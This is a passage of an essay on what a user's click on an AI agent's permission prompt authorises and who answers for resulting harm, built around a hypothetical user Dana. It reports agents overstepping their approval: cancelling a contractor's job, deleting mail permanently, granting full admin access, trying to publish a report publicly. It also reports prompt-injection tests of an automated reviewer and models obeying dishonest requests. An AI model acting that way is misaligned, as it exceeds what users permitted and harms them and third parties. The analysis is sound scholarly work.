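Anthropic has since strengthened its reviewer. In August 2026, it reported a study in which the reviewer blocked 89 percent of commands planted among testers' prompts, and also described work with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, it caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught.

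The extra facts plausibly also help the reviewer judge what an approval covers. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now gets information on whether any exists, which a careful assistant would check. It has also caught at least one clear mismatch between a request and an action, when an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing information and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. But Apollo's attacks were far more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the lower miss rate doesn't show how often the reviewer still treats a real approval as covering more than it does.

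### When the permission is in writing

Software can do much better when someone has written down exactly who may do what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 operations, such as refunds and money transfers, and places each in four situations. The record shows valid permission in two of them but not in the other two, perhaps because someone had withdrawn the permission or because it covered something else. Since the operation is the same in all four situations, a reviewer couldn't do well by treating all refunds as dangerous or all refunds as safe.

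Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewers on 160 of these situations, and two got every one right. Most of the others allowed some forbidden operations and blocked some permitted ones. One built to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because a refund looks equally harmless with or without permission.

The two perfect reviewers did less well on 1,215 requests based on the formal access rules of real software. One was right 99.1 percent of the time, and its only wrong approval let a user view a whole folder because he owned a document inside it. The other wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, including a user's request to see an expense claim she had submitted. Adding this stricter reviewer as a second check removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests.

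These results suggest that models can follow an explicit grant of permission quite reliably. "Clean up the PR" is harder because the user never said what her permission covered, and perhaps had not decided.

### Who decides what counts as overreach

Each of these error rates depends on how the researchers decided which actions went beyond the approval, and they used different methods. Anthropic's 52 overreaches were largely actions that its employees had refused or that someone had objected to later. This is closest to the view that scope depends on what the user intended, since users are usually the best judges of what they meant. Ji, Li and colleagues instead applied a fixed rule that other people's jobs were off limits, even when the request mentioned only "the stale jobs". This resembles the test in agency law, because a reasonable colleague would assume that nobody wants to cancel other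 people's work.

Jing and colleagues had three security experts read the written permissions. The experts initially disagreed about 14 of the 200 situations, even though the permissions were much more explicit than most requests to an agent. No reviewer can be expected to match an answer key that careful people would dispute, and people would probably dispute many more cases if the only evidence were a click and a few casual words.

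Whether the agent overstepped in Dana's case depends on the standard used to judge it. If her objection afterwards were enough to make the deletion an overreach, she could disown anything that turned out badly, including deletions she had wanted at the time. If the wording of the prompt settled the matter, her approval would cover any deletion of mail. The test in agency law avoids both results because it depends on what a reasonable assistant would have understood before acting. But it gives a clear answer here mainly because permanent deletion was plainly unnecessary. If Dana had asked the agent to free up storage space, emptying the trash would have been part of the job, and reasonable people could disagree about whether her approval covered the letters.

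## Should a model question an approval the user may not have understood?

An agent can have reason to doubt a user's approval. If Dana's agent had read the landlord's letters, it would have had reason to think she didn't want them destroyed, but the software would still have allowed the deletion.

Any duty to check with Dana would belong to the company that trains the model and builds the product around it. But the model has access to Dana's mail when it acts, which gives it information the company's designers never had when they wrote one prompt for all users.

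### Acting on a doubtful "yes"

Millum and Bromwich separate the question of whether someone's consent is valid from the question of whether another person may act on it. A doctor may treat a sociable, middle-aged man who consents and whose records mention no mental illness, even if early Alzheimer's disease has left him with no idea what is going on. His consent is invalid, but she has good reason to trust it. Someone who has reason to think the other person didn't understand the request, however, ought not to proceed, because they have reason to think they would be violating that person's rights. A click that is good enough for an agent that has seen nothing odd may therefore not be good enough for one that has seen signs that the user misunderstood.

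This duty doesn't cover every kind of mistake. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His doctor takes him through the form, the risks and the alternatives, and he happily agrees. When she asks a week later whether the risks worry him, he doesn't know what risks she means. He is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. On their account, his consent may well be valid, because he knew what she would inject and she hid nothing. They add that doctors often have a separate professional duty to help patients decide well, which would give her a reason to go over the risks again.

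Dana may have made both kinds of mistake. If she took "delete" to mean "move to the trash", she misunderstood what she was permitting, and an agent with reason to suspect this must not delete anything permanently. If she forgot about the letters, her mistake is more like Miguel's, because it concerns what she would lose. The agent has a reason to mention the letters only if it has a duty to help her decide or to tell her what it has found.

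Medical researchers normally have to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, even though the participants signed a consent form at the start. Dana's approval was also meant to cover later actions, and the agent found the letters in time to mention them.

### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may restrict a competent adult merely for his own good. But he thought a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and leave the choice to him, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

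The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only if it is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance of an important fact can make a choice involuntary. Hard paternalism overrules even people who know exactly what they are doing. Feinberg also thought that riskier and less reversible choices should meet a higher standard of voluntariness, which resembles the sliding threshold that medical ethicists apply to understanding.

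He was writing about criminal law, where interfering means threatening people with punishment. An agent that pauses to mention the letters does nothing so drastic, and it nearly always has time for a warning, since deleting old mail can wait an hour. In practice, the two kinds of paternalism can be told apart by what happens if Dana answers, "I know, delete them," because a soft paternalist would then stop interfering.

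Mill's exception for absorbed people is relevant to a programmer approving her fiftieth prompt during a difficult task. It might justify doing more than giving her a warning she is unlikely to read. But her absorption is temporary, so the natural remedy is for the model to delay a serious action until she takes a break, rather than decide for her.

### What the agent knows and the user doesn't

American agency law requires something similar of people who act for others. Under the Restatement, they must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts they know or should know, if the principal would want those facts or if the facts matter to the job. Suppose a homeowner tells her estate agent to accept an offer of $400,000, and he then learns that another buyer has offered $450,000. He can't accept the lower offer without telling her, even though she instructed him to take it. But the decision is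 still hers, and if she prefers the first buyer, he should sell to that buyer.

The case for such a duty is strong with AI agents because they often have much more information about the action than the user does. A user who sees `python3 setup.py` can't tell what it will do, but the agent can open the file and may have written it. Dana's agent had to choose between a command that moves messages to the trash and one that skips the trash, so it had the information missing from her prompt. It could also count the messages and check how many came from people she had written back to.

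A model that explains a command could still be wrong about its effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged only afterwards that it might have destroyed unsaved work. The model should therefore say what it has checked, since a confident but false explanation could leave the user worse off than no explanation.

### Reasons to take "yes" for an answer

A competent user may find it insulting to have an approval questioned. A programmer who asks an agent to delete a test database doesn't want to be told that deletion is permanent, because she already knows. But few experts would resent hearing that another program wrote to the database ten minutes ago. So an agent should question an approval only when it can offer a particular fact the user may not know, which "Are you sure?" almost never does.

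A harder problem is that the model can't observe what anyone understood. Dana may have clicked within two seconds because she was careless, or because she had thought about her mailbox all week. Sometimes the model can't even tell whether a person is there. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, pointed out that a model running inside another company's software can't know whether an end user exists separately from the developer. The best reply is that the duty to question an approval depends on evidence, and the model does have some. Destroying letters about an open dispute doesn't fit the instruction to "tidy up," and that is evidence of a mistake, however long Dana took to click. Millum and Bromwich accept that further inquiry is sometimes the only way to find out whether somebody has understood. If nothing suggests a mistake, the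 model has no reason to inquire.

More questions also cause more fatigue. Roughly, a question is worth asking if *p* × *a* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the user would refuse if she thought about the matter, *a* is the chance that she reads the question, *L* is the loss that a refusal would prevent, and *c* is the burden of asking.

Suppose a question takes 20 seconds. If the agent wrongly archives a newsletter and Dana can restore it in 10 seconds, asking isn't worthwhile, even if she is certain to object. If the agent wrongly moves a batch of mail to the trash and restoring the batch takes 10 minutes, asking is worthwhile when more than one user in 30 would object, provided they all read the question. If users are so tired that only 5 percent read it, more than two-thirds would have to object. If the mail is lost for good and Dana would have spent 100 hours to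 prevent that, asking is worthwhile when more than one user in 18,000 would object, or more than one in 900 if only 5 percent read the question.

The hours are invented, and the formula leaves out how each question reduces the attention a user gives the next. It also measures only losses, and reading someone's diary without permission would wrong her even if she lost nothing. Still, fatigue seems to be a good reason to avoid most questions, though a poor reason to avoid those about serious, irreversible acts.

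The remaining objection is that the decision belongs to Dana. She is entitled to throw away useful letters, and a model that overrules her approval takes over a decision about her own property. A question, however, leaves the decision with her and gives her more information. The objection does apply to an agent that keeps asking until it gets the answer its training favours, or that mentions only the facts on one side. Selective warnings could control her choice as illegitimately as a doctor's selective disclosure. An agent can avoid most of this by asking one neutrally worded question and accepting her answer.

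### How far to interfere

An agent that doubts an approval has options besides obeying and refusing. The table orders the options roughly from least to most interference.

| Response | What Dana's agent might do | What it leaves to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Announce that it will delete 4,000 messages permanently, then do it | A chance to object if she is watching |
| Choose a reversible route | Move the messages to the trash and report this | Everything, until the trash empties |
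| Narrow the action | Delete the newsletters and leave personal mail alone | The choice about the personal mail |
| Ask one specific question | Ask whether the landlord's letters should go too | The whole decision, after an interruption |
| Decline | Leave the deletion to her | The option of doing it herself |

The order isn't fixed. Moving mail to the trash interrupts Dana less than a question does, but it departs from what she approved without consulting her. An explanation interferes least, but does little good if the agent deletes the messages a second later. Even declining is milder than seizing a man on a bridge, because she can usually still delete the messages by hand. But if she relies on the agent because she can't use a mouse, its refusal may leave her unable to delete them.

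A reversible route also has the moral advantage of leaving the user time to withdraw consent. Millum and Bromwich note that people can withdraw some kinds of consent until a certain point, or while the act is still under way. Permanent deletion ends that possibility at once, while using the trash folder keeps it open for weeks. An agent that uses the trash therefore doesn't have to work out whether Dana understood, because she can find out what happened and change her mind.

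### Less than the user approved, but never more

In all five responses, the agent does what Dana approved or something less. Doubt about an approval can justify doing less than the user approved, but not more.

In an example from Millum and Bromwich, you ask a friend to lend you her car and offer to play the card game she loves in exchange. She says she'll think about it. You know her well, correctly predict that she will agree, and take the car. She is outraged, and it is no defence that she was going to say yes. An agent that acts on an accurate prediction of what Dana would approve likewise lacks her consent.

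The agent can leave Dana's letters alone on a guess that she wouldn't want them deleted, because holding back doesn't need her permission. If the guess is wrong, the agent has done its job badly. Paying an overdue bill does need her permission, so the agent shouldn't do it on a guess that she would want it paid. If that guess is wrong, it has spent her money without authority.

Moving messages to the trash may not even be a compromise, since on Millum and Bromwich's account it may be exactly what Dana permitted.

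Some cautious-looking actions go beyond what the user approved. An agent worried about the letters might copy them to an online storage account before deleting them, or forward them to Dana's lawyer. Both would be meant to protect her, but both send private mail somewhere she never agreed to. The agent needs permission for each thing it does, even when it means well. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's work in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have read it. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

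Doing less can also cause harm. If a user needs a message deleted to hide it from an abusive partner, and the agent quietly moves it to the trash instead, the partner could still find it. So the agent has to report what it did and what it left undone before she relies on the task being complete. Some tasks are dangerous to leave half done. If a user approves cancelling one insurance policy and buying another, an agent that has doubts about the purchase should raise them before it starts on either.

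In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient who never agreed to anything, because the treatment is necessary and nobody can ask the patient. That justification doesn't rest on doubt about an earlier approval, and it doesn't apply to Dana, whom the agent can reach by phone.

### What developers tell their models

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a long passage on this problem from the version OpenAI released on 29 October 2026. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails its users in cases they didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences and to "help the user reflect", for example about an angry email she might regret. The model must not treat its prediction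 of her eventual decision as one she has already made. The borrowed car illustrates this principle. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as saying that the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and offer safer alternatives where needed.

That is soft paternalism, although OpenAI puts it in terms of agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". By that standard, a user who approves a message she didn't understand exercises her agency poorly, so a well-chosen question supports her agency rather than restricting it. One practical reason for the revision, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions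 and meet situations that their instructions don't address.

The 2025 version already included a smaller case similar to Dana's, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI listed this as a misunderstanding of the task and recommended asking clarifying questions where appropriate. It also asked for "extra care" with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and let the model disregard an instruction it suspected was mistaken. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the aim for agents as filling in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

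The rule about side effects used to be a root rule, which no user could override. In the new version, a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice because of what users could already permit. It probably changes nothing for Dana. The 2025 version distinguished defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from weaker ones that context can override, and approving "read, send and delete mail" is hardly an explicit instruction to ignore side effects.

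In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to think and behave, Askell and Carlsmith put more weight on the danger of overcaution, which the company regards as just as real as the risk of harm. They say Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". But helpfulness also has to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and an agent that obeys a careless click may fail to show that care. They generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but accept clear rules where mistakes are severe enough. Permanently deleting personal mail seems to call for a rule, while the agent could use judgment for the rest of the tidying.

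Anthropic is also wary of rules because it fears that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, could come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A model trained to seek confirmation for everything might learn the same thing, and its questions would then produce a record of approvals without helping anybody decide.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct addresses the question less directly. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in "meaningful control" of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Microsoft intends it to guide its models from 2027. Under the code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,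 Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). A model managing a mailbox would therefore have to leave the inbox untidy rather than take an unauthorized shortcut, which fits the principle of less but never more. But a user can have control without understanding, and Dana was formally in control when she clicked "Allow" even if she didn't understand what she was approving.

These documents describe how models should behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, so the examples give little help with hard cases. Help would be useful when, for example, a user has approved a deletion that fits the words of her request but would destroy something she may still need.

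### When a product overrides an approval

Some products already override approvals that users gave explicitly. In Claude Code's auto mode, a narrow rule that allows a particular command still works. But Anthropic suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program, until the user switches to another mode, because commands could otherwise skip the automated reviewer entirely. Such rules are common, so this affects many people. Auto mode also bans sending code or passwords to outside destinations, even if the user asks the agent to do so.

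When auto mode sets aside broad permission rules, its purpose looks like soft paternalism, since many users who approved those rules probably wanted fewer interruptions and didn't realise how much they were allowing. But the procedure doesn't fit Feinberg's definition, because auto mode doesn't try to find out who understood. It treats an expert who knows exactly what a Python rule permits the same way as a beginner, and it doesn't restore the rule even if the expert confirms that they understand it.

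The user can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut on the command line, or run a blocked command herself. Auto mode therefore works more like a default she can override than a prohibition. Overriding it takes a deliberate step, which is some evidence that she wants the command to run, but it doesn't show that she understands the command any better than before.

A user who wants one well-understood exception must either run the command by hand or switch to another mode, where she loses the reviewer's protection for everything else. OpenAI's Auto-review interferes less because it lets the user approve a retry of one refused action. Anthropic also leaves the settings file unchanged. That respects the user's choice for later, but anyone who opens the file will find her rule still there and could easily believe it is in force.

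The ban on sending out passwords is closer to hard paternalism, since a user can't lift it within auto mode, however well she understands what she is approving. But it overrules her for her own good only when the secrets are entirely hers, and she can still send those herself. Often the code belongs to an employer, and the passwords may protect customers, so her approval couldn't waive everyone's rights. Companies can also add prohibitions that their staff's requests won't override, and an employer who does that is protecting its own property.

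How people came to be in auto mode also matters. Someone who turned it on chose to have a reviewer, much as a person might ask a friend to hold her car keys for the evening. But auto mode is now the default, so some users never chose it. Anthropic shows them a notice, which is better than not telling them. Still, if a quick click doesn't show that Dana understood her agent's powers, dismissing a notice doesn't show that she agreed to have her earlier approvals set aside.

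### Dana's mailbox at three levels of stakes

Suppose first that the agent is only about to archive 600 newsletters. Dana's approval clearly covers this, a mistake would take seconds to undo, and a question would bother her more than the mistake would. Whether or not she read the prompt attentively, the agent should archive them and tell her afterwards how many it archived.

Now suppose the agent proposes to clear out the 4,000 old messages. She approved "delete", but she may not have meant "permanently". Asking her would help only if she were likely to read the question. Moving the messages to the trash is better, because it tidies her mailbox whichever she meant. The agent should then tell her when the trash will empty, and that several hundred of the messages came from people she had answered. This is less than she approved, but if she wanted the messages gone for good, she can empty the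 trash herself with one click.

The stakes are highest if Dana says she is out of storage and wants everything old deleted permanently. Mail in the trash often still takes up storage, so moving it there to keep the deletion reversible would defeat her purpose. The agent can first delete the newsletters and leave the landlord's letters in place. It should then ask specifically about the letters, and mention that the dispute seems to be open and that courts can penalise people who destroy evidence. Dana would want to know that, and she is unlikely to think of it while clearing out a mailbox.

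She may reply that she has paper copies, or that the case settled last week. The agent should then delete the letters, because she knows things about her life that aren't in her mail. Refusing after that answer would be hard paternalism, unless the agent refused for the landlord's sake because it had reason to think she was destroying evidence to cheat him.

She might also answer "yes" in two seconds, as she did the first time. This "yes" would still be better evidence than the first, because the question concerned a few letters rather than a whole mailbox, included the fact most likely to change her mind, and came when something was at stake. No further question could rule out that she isn't reading, and an agent that kept asking would never finish. For more assurance, the agent could label the two buttons "Keep the landlord's letters" and "Delete them too", so that even a hasty reader has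 to choose between outcomes. After that it should do as she says.

What Dana understood doesn't matter for the email to the contractor, because cancelling a job was never part of tidying up. Guessing that she had lost interest in the project did not give the agent permission to cancel the job. If it noticed that the contractor was waiting for an answer, it could have told her.

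## Who answers for the harm after an approval?

Suppose Dana's contractor had already bought $900 of timber when he received the email cancelling his job. Someone should pay for the timber, but we can't determine who just by deciding whether Dana's click was valid consent. Yue took the blame for deletions she had forbidden, and a surgeon is responsible for a careless cut even though the patient agreed to the operation.

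Likewise, Dana can complain that the agent did the work badly even if her approval was valid. People sometimes agree to bear the risk of a bad outcome, for example before a parachute jump. But permission to "read, send and delete mail" doesn't specify who bears the losses.

### People who never saw the prompt

Dana could not waive the contractor's rights by clicking "Allow." If their agreement requires her to pay for materials when she cancels, he can reasonably bill her, because the message came from her address and he had no reason to doubt it. Dana may then be entitled to recover the $900 from the company, since its agent went beyond her request.

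This is hard on Dana, who has to pay first and argue later, but the alternative is worse. The contractor would have to find out whether a person or a program wrote each customer's email, or pursue a software company he has never dealt with.

If the agent had forwarded a friend's letter about an illness, the company also could not answer the friend's complaint by pointing to Dana's approval. The company might be less blameworthy, though, if it reasonably assumed that customers share only what they are free to share.

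### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, a record of Dana's click makes her easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

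Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they mishandled a stall they could have corrected. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

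Elish's point about how regulators certify autopilots applies closely to permission prompts. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Dana's agent likewise waited for her answer and then used only the powers she had granted, so if that is all the software had to do, any mistake must be hers.

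Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had traced the fault before the story came out. If an agent deleted the wrong virtual machines, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, people would probably blame its maker too. Users are more likely to be blamed when the software works as designed.

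Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, and leaves legal liability aside. Her cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. She does suggest that it could affect the law, because people who believe they are at fault may not use their rights. Someone who calls the loss of her inbox a "rookie mistake" is unlikely to ask the developer for compensation.

### When the user really was careless

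One could reply that some operators deserve the blame. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the road, but video showed her glancing down just before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

Investigators then reported that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. If the driver wasn't watching, her fault and Uber's don't excuse each other, because blame isn't a fixed amount that one party can use up. Similarly, courts in most American states usually reduce a careless claimant's damages rather than refuse them altogether.

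A user can be negligent without being the only one at fault. Whether she was negligent depends partly on whether the check she skipped would have revealed the danger. Dana could have read the prompt ten times without learning that deletions were permanent. But she was a little careless not to copy the landlord's letters somewhere safe before letting a new program into her mailbox. A programmer with no backup who approves a command that plainly erases a project has a much weaker excuse.

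People who make this reply also tend to consider one click at a time, but reading a thousand prompts takes hours. It is fair to call a user careless if she reads none of them, but less fair if she reads most and misses the dangerous one late in the afternoon.

### How far a company may rely on the click

A company can predict roughly how many users will read a particular prompt, though not which ones. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about one planted command in seven. If a company expected its customers to do about the same and made their approval the only safeguard, it would be accepting that about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would run. Each customer might be partly to blame for her own lapse, but the company would still be responsible for choosing a design in which that many lapses did damage.

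How much the company may still rely on the click depends on what else it could have done to prevent the harm. In Dana's case, a trash folder would have prevented most of it and taken almost no effort to add. Similarly, under American product liability law, a warning doesn't make up for leaving out a reasonable safer design, though courts haven't settled whether software like this counts as a product.

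A good argument against making companies pay for every loss from a careless approval is that careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones, and everyone would have less reason to read before approving. The argument is much weaker against making companies pay for losses that a cheap change would have prevented, particularly if careless users still bear part of the cost.

### Instructions that leave the method open

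Dana didn't know what her agent would do, but some users may prefer not to know. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine can cheat for them without explicit orders.

Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

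| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. They could earn more from a given set of rolls only by misreporting them, so anyone who thought about the dial would have known that turning it towards profit meant misreporting. But they didn't have to put the lie into words, and Köbis and colleagues think this made people feel less bad about cheating.

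Agents usually take instructions in ordinary language, so the researchers next had 390 people write instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that people asked for more of it from machines than from humans. The agents differed more in how often they obeyed. In this die task and another about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models obeyed about 95 percent of such requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

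Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current agents behave. The findings about people will probably stay relevant longer, but they cover only small sums and lies that participants could easily foresee.

"Get my deposit back, whatever it takes" is an instruction much like the dial. If the agent sends the landlord an invented receipt, the user can say she never asked for one. The right not to know doesn't protect her, because she is avoiding information about a wrong to somebody else, whereas the Jehovah's Witness who didn't want to hear about a transfusion was refusing information about his own treatment. American criminal law has a doctrine for this, wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

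Dana's ignorance was different, because she suspected nothing and would have wanted to be told. A company is also deliberately ignorant if it suspects that nobody reads its prompts but avoids measuring this so that it can keep relying on them. It has no better excuse than the user who turned the dial.

Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A prompt that makes this claim harder can protect people other than the user. If an agent asks, "Send the landlord this receipt, which I made up?", the user must either refuse, which benefits the landlord, or take responsibility for the lie.

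### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The comments also leave room for courts to adapt the definition if programs one day act autonomously.

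If Dana's agent bought a plane ticket from an airline's website, she could be bound by the purchase even if no prompt had appeared. The airline needs to know whether it has sold a seat, and it can't see her permission settings.

The act also lets people undo some mistakes, such as typing 11 instead of 1 at an automated checkout, if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer has to tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. A confirmation screen normally counts as such a chance, whether or not the buyer reads it. This is close to the view that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and it gives sellers a reason to add confirmation screens to protect themselves.

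This rule wouldn't help Dana much. It covers an individual's own mistake in dealing with someone else's program, but her agent emailed a human contractor. Even if the agent had ordered eleven heaters from an online shop instead, the mistake would have been the agent's, which the rule doesn't clearly cover. She might argue that clicking "Allow" was a mistake in dealing with the company's program, but even if she won, legally undoing the click wouldn't bring back her letters.

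### Consent under European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard for when a click counts as consent. Consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Under the regulation's introductory text, consent is also presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data when that would be appropriate.

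If Dana lived in the EU, someone could dispute whether her click counted as consent. It was a clear action, but it approved reading, sending and deleting together, and the prompt didn't say that deletions were permanent. A log of her click would not prove that she was informed.

The company might not need Dana's consent, however. The GDPR also permits using a person's data when necessary for a contract with them, and the company could say that it had to read Dana's mail to provide the service she asked for. It would have more trouble showing that tidying required permanent deletion. Her letters also contain data about her landlord and her friends, and she can't consent for them, so the company needs another legal basis for handling their data.

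### When the website objects

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, American courts had to consider an agent that its user wanted on a website but the website's owner did not. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

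On 9 March 2026, a district judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon's terms controlled access. The judge found that Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

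The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed this on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, "accesses" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity does not. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

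The court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under these two laws, not that a customer's permission overrides a website's objection. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, for example in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In comments published with the post, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Before the appeal ruling, IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had argued that if anyone was breaking Amazon's conditions, it was the customers.

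Elish's worry seems relevant here. The developer escaped liability because the court treated its user as the one who acted. But the judges were also trying to protect users from prosecution, and nothing in the ruling suggests they thought users had done anything wrong.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity's assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent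 breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon's customers clicked to accept its conditions, probably without reading them, and later clicked to let an agent shop for them. Amazon is using the first click against the second. If unread approvals count for little, Amazon's evidence of agreement is no better than Perplexity's or Meta's. But Amazon doesn't need to rely on agreement alone, because a shop can usually decide who to let in. A shop could turn away a friend Dana sent to buy her groceries, but turning Dana away for wearing glasses would seem strange. The appeals court treated the assistant more like the glasses, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". An agent that picks the product and pays for it also has a lot in common with the friend.

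### Where law and morality diverge

The Perplexity ruling depended heavily on the route the data took. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that an agent is at greater legal risk if it doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay. The route matters under a law about entering computers, but it has almost no moral importance. Whichever route the data takes, the customer wants the same purchase, Amazon objects to it, and Perplexity's software makes the same choices.

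The law also has reason to bind people to things they never permitted, because the airline and the contractor have to be able to rely on the messages they receive. It may treat an agent's act as Dana's even when blaming her would be unfair, so she could owe the contractor $900 without having wronged him.

In other cases, a company may be legally safe but still in the wrong. A court might enforce a clause in which Dana accepted all risk of lost data, especially if she saw a clear notice of the terms. That would decide who pays, but the company would still have destroyed letters it could easily have kept.

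### Dividing responsibility for Dana's losses

In the example so far, one company both built Dana's agent and offered it to her, but often a developer builds an agent and another business deploys it. Suppose her mail provider deployed this one, chose which access rights to request and wrote the prompt. The three views of approval then divide responsibility for the landlord's letters differently.

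| View | Dana | Developer | Mail provider |
|---|---|---|---|
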